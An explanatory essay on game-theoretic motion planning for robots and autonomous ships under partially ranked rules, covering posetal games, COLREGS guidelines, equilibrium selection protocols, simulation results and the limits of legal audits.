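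The progress guarantee applies only in very light traffic. If the smallest loop in the road network has M grid cells outside its junctions, the whole network must contain fewer than M − 1 cars. With a smallest loop of 40 cells, the limit is 38 cars, however large the network is. Cai and colleagues call this bound conservative, and their simulations support this, with no collisions or deadlocks in 300 runs that exceeded the bound on three maps. The guarantee is also only that a car will "eventually" arrive, with no deadline. Within the 250 steps of a run, an average of 77%, 36% and 43% of cars reached their destinations on the three maps, though the others weren't necessarily stuck, since new cars kept appearing.

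The protocol also assumes perfect sensing, perfect communication and traffic lights at every junction, and it leaves out pedestrians and cyclists. Its method of settling conflicts is also a value judgement. An ambulance that has been moving freely has no tokens, so if it needs to change lanes, it must yield to a delivery van that has been held up for three steps. Giving ambulances extra tokens would fix this, but somebody would then have to check that the other cars still get their turn.

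Cars travelling in opposite directions don't send each other requests, and the progress proof assumes that no obstacle lies on the drivable road. The protocol therefore doesn't guarantee that a car behind debris will ever get past it.

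## Games between agents with ranked objectives

Two cars that meet at debris in the road can know each other's rankings and still crash, because the best choice for each car depends on what the other one does. Game theory studies choices of this kind, but it usually gives each player a single number to maximise, which doesn't suit agents whose rules are only partly ranked. Zanardi, Zardini and colleagues (2021), in *Posetal Games*, let each player judge outcomes by several measures whose priorities are only partially ordered. ("Posetal" comes from "poset", short for partially ordered set.)

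### Two robots in a corridor

A posetal game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of actions and a ranking of measures. The players' actions together produce an outcome, and each player compares outcomes as in a rulebook. An action is a *best response* if the player has no strictly better action, given what the others are doing. An *equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best response.

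The words "strictly better" matter when a ranking has gaps. In an example that Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, adapt from Zanardi and colleagues, two robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Each has to avoid a collision, keep enough clearance and stay inside a marked area. Avoiding a collision comes first, and the other two rules are incomparable. If the right-hand robot's path is fixed, the left-hand robot has four paths to choose from:

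- Path *b* leads to a collision.
- Paths *a* and *c* stay inside the area but pass too close, by the same amount.
- Path *d* keeps enough clearance but leaves the area.

Paths *a*, *c* and *d* are all better than *b*. Paths *a* and *c* tie, and *d* is incomparable with both, so all three are best responses for the left-hand robot.

Now let both robots choose. Each can either squeeze past inside the area or step out of it, and one robot outside is enough to give both of them room:

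| | Right robot squeezes past | Right robot steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Left robot squeezes past | Both too close | Enough room, right robot outside |
| Left robot steps out | Enough room, left robot outside | Enough room, both outside |

If both robots step out of the area, either one would do better by coming back in, since there would still be enough room. The other three combinations are equilibria. When both squeeze past, for instance, either robot could gain clearance by stepping out, but it would leave the area, and neither the clearance rule nor the rule about staying in the area outranks the other.

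This kind of equilibrium is less stable than an ordinary one, because a robot can switch to an incomparable action without doing worse under the ranking. If both robots switch at the same moment from squeezing past to stepping out, they end up in the one combination that isn't an equilibrium. So they have to agree on an equilibrium and keep to it.

### Why refinement never adds an equilibrium

The robots' designers can fill the gap by ranking clearance against staying in the area. They don't have to make the same choice:

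| Left robot puts first | Right robot puts first | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Both squeeze past, only left steps out, only right steps out |
| Clearance | Neither | Only left steps out, only right steps out |
| Clearance | Clearance | Only left steps out, only right steps out |
| Area | Area | Both squeeze past |
| Clearance | Area | Only left steps out |

Every equilibrium in the later rows also appears in the first row. Zanardi and colleagues show that, in general, refining the players' rankings can remove equilibria but never add any.

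If a combination of actions isn't an equilibrium, some player has a strictly better action. A refinement keeps every strict preference, so that action is still strictly better afterwards and the combination still isn't an equilibrium. This assumes that the available actions stay the same.

*Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2024) cites an older result that goes in the other direction. Under strong conditions, the equilibria of a game with gaps in its rankings are exactly those that appear in some game obtained by filling those gaps. The same holds in the corridor, where each of the three original equilibria remains an equilibrium under some ranking of the two rules.

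A refinement can also remove every equilibrium. For example, suppose a cleaning robot and a security robot can each take the north or the south corridor, and all four combinations are legal. Their makers then add private goals. The cleaning robot should have a corridor to itself, and the security robot should follow the cleaning robot. If they are in the same corridor, the cleaning robot does better by switching, and if they are in different ones, the security robot does, so none of the four combinations is an equilibrium any more.

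Zanardi and colleagues give two conditions on the players' preferences, either of which guarantees that an equilibrium exists when the number of actions is finite. *Co-Design of Complex Systems* (Zardini, 2024) mentions that the proof uses potential games. In a potential game, a single measure for the whole group rises whenever one player improves its own outcome. The measure can't keep rising through a finite number of combinations of actions, so the improvements eventually stop at an equilibrium. The cleaning and security robots would keep switching forever, so their game is not a potential game.

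### Private goals below the law

Lercher and colleagues use the refinement result to keep the law separate from a company's own goals. They start with a legal game, in which each agent has only the measures and priorities that the law prescribes. They call a combination of actions legal if every agent breaks the law as little as it can, given what the others do. The legal combinations are therefore the equilibria of this game.

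A manufacturer may refine its own agent's ranking with the safe changes known from rulebooks, such as adding private goals below all the legal ones. Every equilibrium of the resulting game is also an equilibrium of the legal game. This holds whatever the private goals are, so nobody has to inspect them and the manufacturer can keep them secret.

These private goals rank below the other rules, so they only break ties. In the corridor, a goal of saving energy can settle the choice between *a* and *c*, but not between *a* and *d*. To settle the second choice, the manufacturer has to rank clearance against staying in the area.

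The guarantee also covers only equilibria. The game between the cleaning and security robots has no equilibria, and therefore no illegal ones, so it satisfies the guarantee. But the guarantee doesn't determine what the robots should do.

### A ship with two duties

These games are mainly applied at sea. The 1972 international collision regulations (COLREGS) give each ship in an encounter one of two roles. A give-way vessel must change course clearly enough to remove the risk of collision, and a stand-on vessel must keep its course and speed.

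| Encounter | Gives way | Stands on |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | The overtaking ship, to either side | The ship in front |
| Head-on | Both ships, to starboard (right) | Neither |
| Crossing | The ship coming from the left, to starboard | The ship coming from the right |

Avoiding a collision takes precedence over the give-way and stand-on roles. A ship may depart from the rules to escape immediate danger, and a stand-on vessel has to manoeuvre if the give-way vessel doesn't do enough.

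The roles are defined only for pairs of ships. Suppose a fast ship is overtaking a freighter while a third ship crosses from the freighter's right. The freighter has to hold its course for the overtaking ship and turn to starboard for the crossing ship. COLREGS don't specify which duty it should break.

A human captain can use judgement here, but a program needs a rule. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026) describes the code as goal-based and non-mandatory. A binding framework should follow by 2032, according to The News International's *First global rulebook for autonomous ships to arrive on July 1* (2026). Lercher and colleagues read the code as requiring autonomous ships to comply with COLREGS, in which case the freighter's problem would apply to them too.

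Their solution begins with a *guideline*, a partial order of abstract legal concerns that a regulator writes once for all encounters. The one for COLREGS is very small:

- avoiding collisions ≻ giving way
- avoiding collisions ≻ standing on

Giving way and standing on are incomparable. In each encounter, software creates three measures for every other ship nearby, one for each concern, and ranks them according to the guideline. A ship that meets two others therefore has six measures. The collision measure is the highest relative speed at which the two ships touch, or zero if they don't. Measures for the same concern but different ships are incomparable, because the law doesn't favour any particular ship.

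A freighter must turn to give way to a crossing ship but hold course to stand on for an overtaking one, so either choice breaks a duty. If neither leads to a collision, the two choices are incomparable and both are legal.

### Changing the law

A regulator could settle the freighter's case by adding the priority giving way ≻ standing on, which many existing programs already assume. The freighter would then have to turn. If a new priority contradicts the existing ones, it creates a cycle in the ranking, and the priorities in that cycle are the ones that conflict.

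A regulator can also split a concern into more specific ones. COLREGS already rank ships, with those that nobody can steer at the top, followed by those with restricted manoeuvrability, fishing vessels, sailing vessels and ordinary powered vessels. A new guideline could require a ship to fulfil its duties towards the highest-ranked ships first.

Both changes refine the guideline, so they can make legal behaviour illegal but not the reverse.

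Local rules are a partial exception. COLREGS let them take precedence, as with the United States' special provisions for the Great Lakes. Lercher and colleagues rank the local rules above COLREGS. The combined guideline refines the local rules but not COLREGS, so it may permit actions on the Great Lakes that are illegal on the open sea. Local exceptions are meant to allow this, but a company can't assume that a ship approved under one guideline complies with the other.

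### Agreeing without revealing private goals

An encounter usually has several equilibria, and the ships have to choose the same one. Lercher and colleagues select it with a public score that totals all the ships' violations. Collisions come first, then give-way and stand-on violations together, and a fixed rule breaks remaining ties. If every ship knew every other ship's full ranking, each could work out the selected equilibrium by itself. Since companies are unlikely to publish their rankings, the paper offers two protocols that don't require them to.

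In the first, called *belief play*, each ship knows which paths the others could take but not their private goals:

1. Each ship builds its own version of the game. It uses its true ranking for itself and assumes that the others have only the legal one.
2. It lists all the equilibria of this version and sends them to the others.
3. The ships keep only the equilibria that are on every list.
4. They choose the one with the best public score.

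The corridor robots can use the same method. Suppose the left robot privately puts clearance first and the right robot puts the area first:

| Combination | On the left robot's list | On the right robot's list |
|---|---|---|
| Both squeeze past | No | Yes |
| Only left steps out | Yes | Yes |
| Only right steps out | Yes | No |

The robots agree that the left robot steps out, which is the only equilibrium of the game with their true rankings. In general, the combinations of actions that appear on every robot's list are exactly the true equilibria. A true equilibrium is on every list because each robot's assumptions about the others leave out priorities but never add any, and the refinement result guarantees that leaving out priorities does not remove a true equilibrium. Conversely, a combination on every list is a true equilibrium because each robot has checked its own action against its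 own true ranking.

The ships can also stop early. Any combination that is already on every list is a true equilibrium, although a better one might have turned up later. If no combination is on every list yet, the ships can use any proposal and still act legally, but one of them may have a private reason to deviate.

Belief play does not fully hide a robot's priorities. The right robot knows that it would be legal for both to squeeze past, so when this option is missing from the left robot's list, it can infer that the left robot puts clearance first. A robot can also gain by lying. If both put clearance first, the honest result is a tie between the two combinations in which one steps out. If the left robot pretends to put staying in the area first, the only combination on both lists is the one in which the right robot steps out. The left robot then stays inside and keeps its clearance without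 doing anything illegal. The paper assumes that every robot follows the protocol.

The second protocol, *distributed iterative best response*, does not require ships to know each other's goals or possible paths. The ships share an initial plan containing one path for each ship. Each ship in turn replaces its own path with a best response to the others. When a full round brings no change, the plan is an equilibrium. It may not be the equilibrium with the best score, so the ships can start again from other plans and compare the results. With the cleaning and security robots, the protocol would never finish.

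### Seven encounters

Lercher and colleagues tested all this in simulation, on five layouts plus two variants with a fishing vessel. The ships were 175 or 305 metres long and mostly started at 5 m/s (about 10 knots). Each chose a complete path before the encounter began, from a fixed list of turns, sideways shifts and speed changes. None of the chosen equilibria contained a collision, but five of the seven broke other rules:

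| Encounter | Ships | Stand-on violations | Give-way violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing, one fishing vessel | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Triangle, one fishing vessel | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Crossing and overtaking | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Four ships of different classes | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| "Gauntlet" | 4 | 1 | 1 |

They then audited each of the 13 violations by looking at the other paths open to the ship responsible. A violation is *unsatisfiable* if none of these paths complies with the rule. It is *forced* if some path complies, but the ship can't reduce the violation without doing worse on a measure of higher or incomparable priority. All 13 violations were forced.

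In the triangle, each ship must give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other. All three turn to starboard, which breaks their stand-on duties. Each ship had two alternative paths that would have kept this duty, but both would have worsened its give-way violation.

Under these definitions, every violation in a legal equilibrium is forced or unsatisfiable, so none could have failed the audit. If a ship could reduce a violation while doing worse only on lower-priority measures, that path would be strictly better, and the ship's actual path wouldn't be a best response. The audit is still useful for checking the software and showing an investigator which rules conflicted. But "forced" is a strong word for these violations. If a freighter turns, one can say that its duty to the crossing ship forced it to break its duty to the overtaking one, and if it holds course, one can say the opposite.

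The triangle also shows how refinement reduces the number of equilibria. Its 68,921 combinations of paths include 102 legal equilibria. After each ship adds private goals (reach the destination, then keep the trip short), 17 remain. If one ship then puts giving way first, 11 remain, and if another puts standing on first, 6 remain. In the version with a fishing vessel, adding the hierarchy of ships to the law reduces the legal equilibria from 92 to 50. In the 42 that disappear, a powered ship fails to give way to the fishing vessel.

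### Catching ships that ignore the rules

An auditor can use the same definitions to look for defectors, meaning ships that don't put the law above their private goals. The auditor checks whether a ship's path was a legal best response to the other ships' paths. This requires a list of the paths the ship could have taken, but not knowledge of any ship's private goals.

In four trials, one ship went straight to its destination at full speed while the others responded legally. The test identified the defector in all cases according to the abstract, but in three out of four according to the results section. The exception was a ship called Bravo in the crossing and overtaking encounter. Bravo had to stand on for both other ships, so the law required it to go straight ahead, which it also did in the chosen equilibrium.

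It seems right that Bravo passes, since a ship shouldn't be found in violation for its attitude alone. But as Lercher and colleagues acknowledge, a ship that refuses to change its plans can push the others towards an equilibrium that suits it, as long as its own path is legal. One remedy might be to fix who commits first. *Who Plays First?*, by Hu, Dragotto and colleagues, presents an algorithm that finds the best order of commitment for a group of robots as a whole. A ship that accepts this order could no longer gain by acting as though it were first.

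### The cost of finding an equilibrium

The paper measures cost in messages, each containing one combination of paths, and gives no running times:

| Encounter | Combinations of paths | Messages, belief play | Messages, one run of best response | Starts needed for the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 68,921 | 159 | 11.4 | 5 |
| Crossing and overtaking | 12,960 | 22 | 11.4 | 10 |
| Four ships of different classes | 164,934 | 124 | 17.6 | 10 |
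| Gauntlet | 104,975 | 271 | 16.8 | More than 20 |

The figures for best response are averages over 15 runs, and the last column covers only trials with 1, 5, 10 and 20 starts. A single run took about three rounds and far fewer messages than belief play, but every restart adds messages. Ten starts in the crossing and overtaking encounter took about 114 messages, five times as many as belief play. Twenty starts in the gauntlet took about 336, compared with 271 for belief play, and still fell slightly short of the best score. If the ships need the best equilibrium and know one another's possible paths, belief play often needs fewer messages.

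Computing is the bigger obstacle. For belief play, each ship searched every combination of paths. With 41 paths per ship, as in the triangle, four ships have 2.8 million combinations and six have 4.75 billion. The four-ship encounters were manageable because their ships averaged only around 18 to 20 paths each. A busy strait would need a much better search method, and Lercher and colleagues list real-time solvers as future work.

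*Games of ordered preference* are like posetal games, except that each player ranks all its objectives in a single order. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2024) introduces them with an example of two vehicles on a motorway, for which staying below the speed limit is a secondary goal. These games are also hard to solve. According to *Breaking exponential complexity in games of ordered preference* (2026), the existing method needs a number of variables that grows exponentially with the number of priority levels. That paper proposes a more compact formulation, while *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) accepts approximate answers.

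### Who writes the list of paths?

Every verdict in the audit depends on the list of paths. A violation that was forced with 41 paths might have been avoidable with a 42nd, such as slowing down a little earlier. A richer list could also change a verdict of "unsatisfiable", as Lercher and colleagues acknowledge. In the crossing and overtaking encounter, Bravo had only four paths.

This gives manufacturers an incentive to write software that considers few options. The auditor compares a ship's path only with the alternatives on the software's list, so a shorter list makes the path easier to justify. A regulator would probably have to specify a minimum list for each type of ship, based on what the hull and engine can do.

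Each ship's list of paths also affects which equilibrium the ships choose. The public score adds give-way and stand-on violations after dividing each by its median size across the paths in the game. A ship can change these medians, and so the relative weight of the two duties, by listing very bad paths that it will never take.

### Ships outside the agreement

Both protocols need every ship to take part, and for a long time most ships at sea will have human crews who don't exchange lists of equilibria. An autonomous ship can predict a crewed ship's path and choose a legal best response to it, but that choice is only as good as the prediction. In the defector trials, the other ships responded to the defector's entire path, but in practice they would learn that path only as the defector sailed it.

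Ships that choose a complete path in advance also can't apply the COLREGS safeguard that requires a stand-on vessel to act when the other ship doesn't give way. Lercher and colleagues want the ships to solve the game repeatedly as the encounter develops. But a ship would then learn about the others from their behaviour, and one wrong guess about their priorities would break the guarantee. For example, if a ship turns early because of a fishing net, its neighbours might conclude that it always puts giving way first, and wrongly discard some true equilibria.

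Kulkarni and colleagues study players who react to each other's earlier moves. They prove that an equilibrium always exists when two players with incomplete rankings take turns, but their proof doesn't cover games with more players or moves whose results are uncertain.

Pruekprasert, Zhang and colleagues (2019) model a junction without traffic lights where some vehicles ignore the right of way. Each vehicle calculates an equilibrium from its own beliefs about who has priority. This lets a careful car allow for a reckless one. But if two careful cars have different beliefs, they are solving different games and may choose incompatible actions.

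### Is a legal equilibrium fair?

An auditor can confirm that each ship did its best under the law, given what the others did. In the corridor, a combination passes this test if only one robot steps out, whether the left or the right. These two combinations have equal public scores, so the fixed tie-breaking rule decides between them. If that rule selects the robot with the lower serial number, the same robot will step out every time the two meet. Taking turns would be fairer, for instance by using tokens like those in Cai and colleagues' traffic protocol.

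The public score leaves out delay and fuel because these are private goals. An equilibrium in which one ship makes a long detour for all the others can therefore score as well as one in which every ship turns a little. Lercher and colleagues set out to measure how much private preferences harm the group but report no figure. *How Bad is Selfish Driving?* calculates limits on how inefficient any equilibrium of a driving game can be, which is useful when finding the best one takes too long. Even an efficient equilibrium can put the whole burden on one driver.

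Selecting an equilibrium by score also means weighing giving way against standing on, which COLREGS don't rank. In the crossing and overtaking encounter, the selected equilibrium met every give-way duty and broke two stand-on duties. Most sailors may well want that result, but it came from the formula for the score, not from the guideline.

Gaps in the guideline create a worse problem for collisions. The guideline doesn't rank collisions with different ships against each other, so a manufacturer may rank them privately. A shipping company could program its freighters to treat hitting another of its own ships as worse than hitting a fishing boat at the same speed. A freighter that had to hit one of them would steer into the fishing boat and still pass the audit. Leaving the two collisions unranked therefore doesn't ensure that they are treated equally. To require equal treatment, the regulator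 would have to replace the separate collision measures with a single measure that counts collisions with all ships equally.
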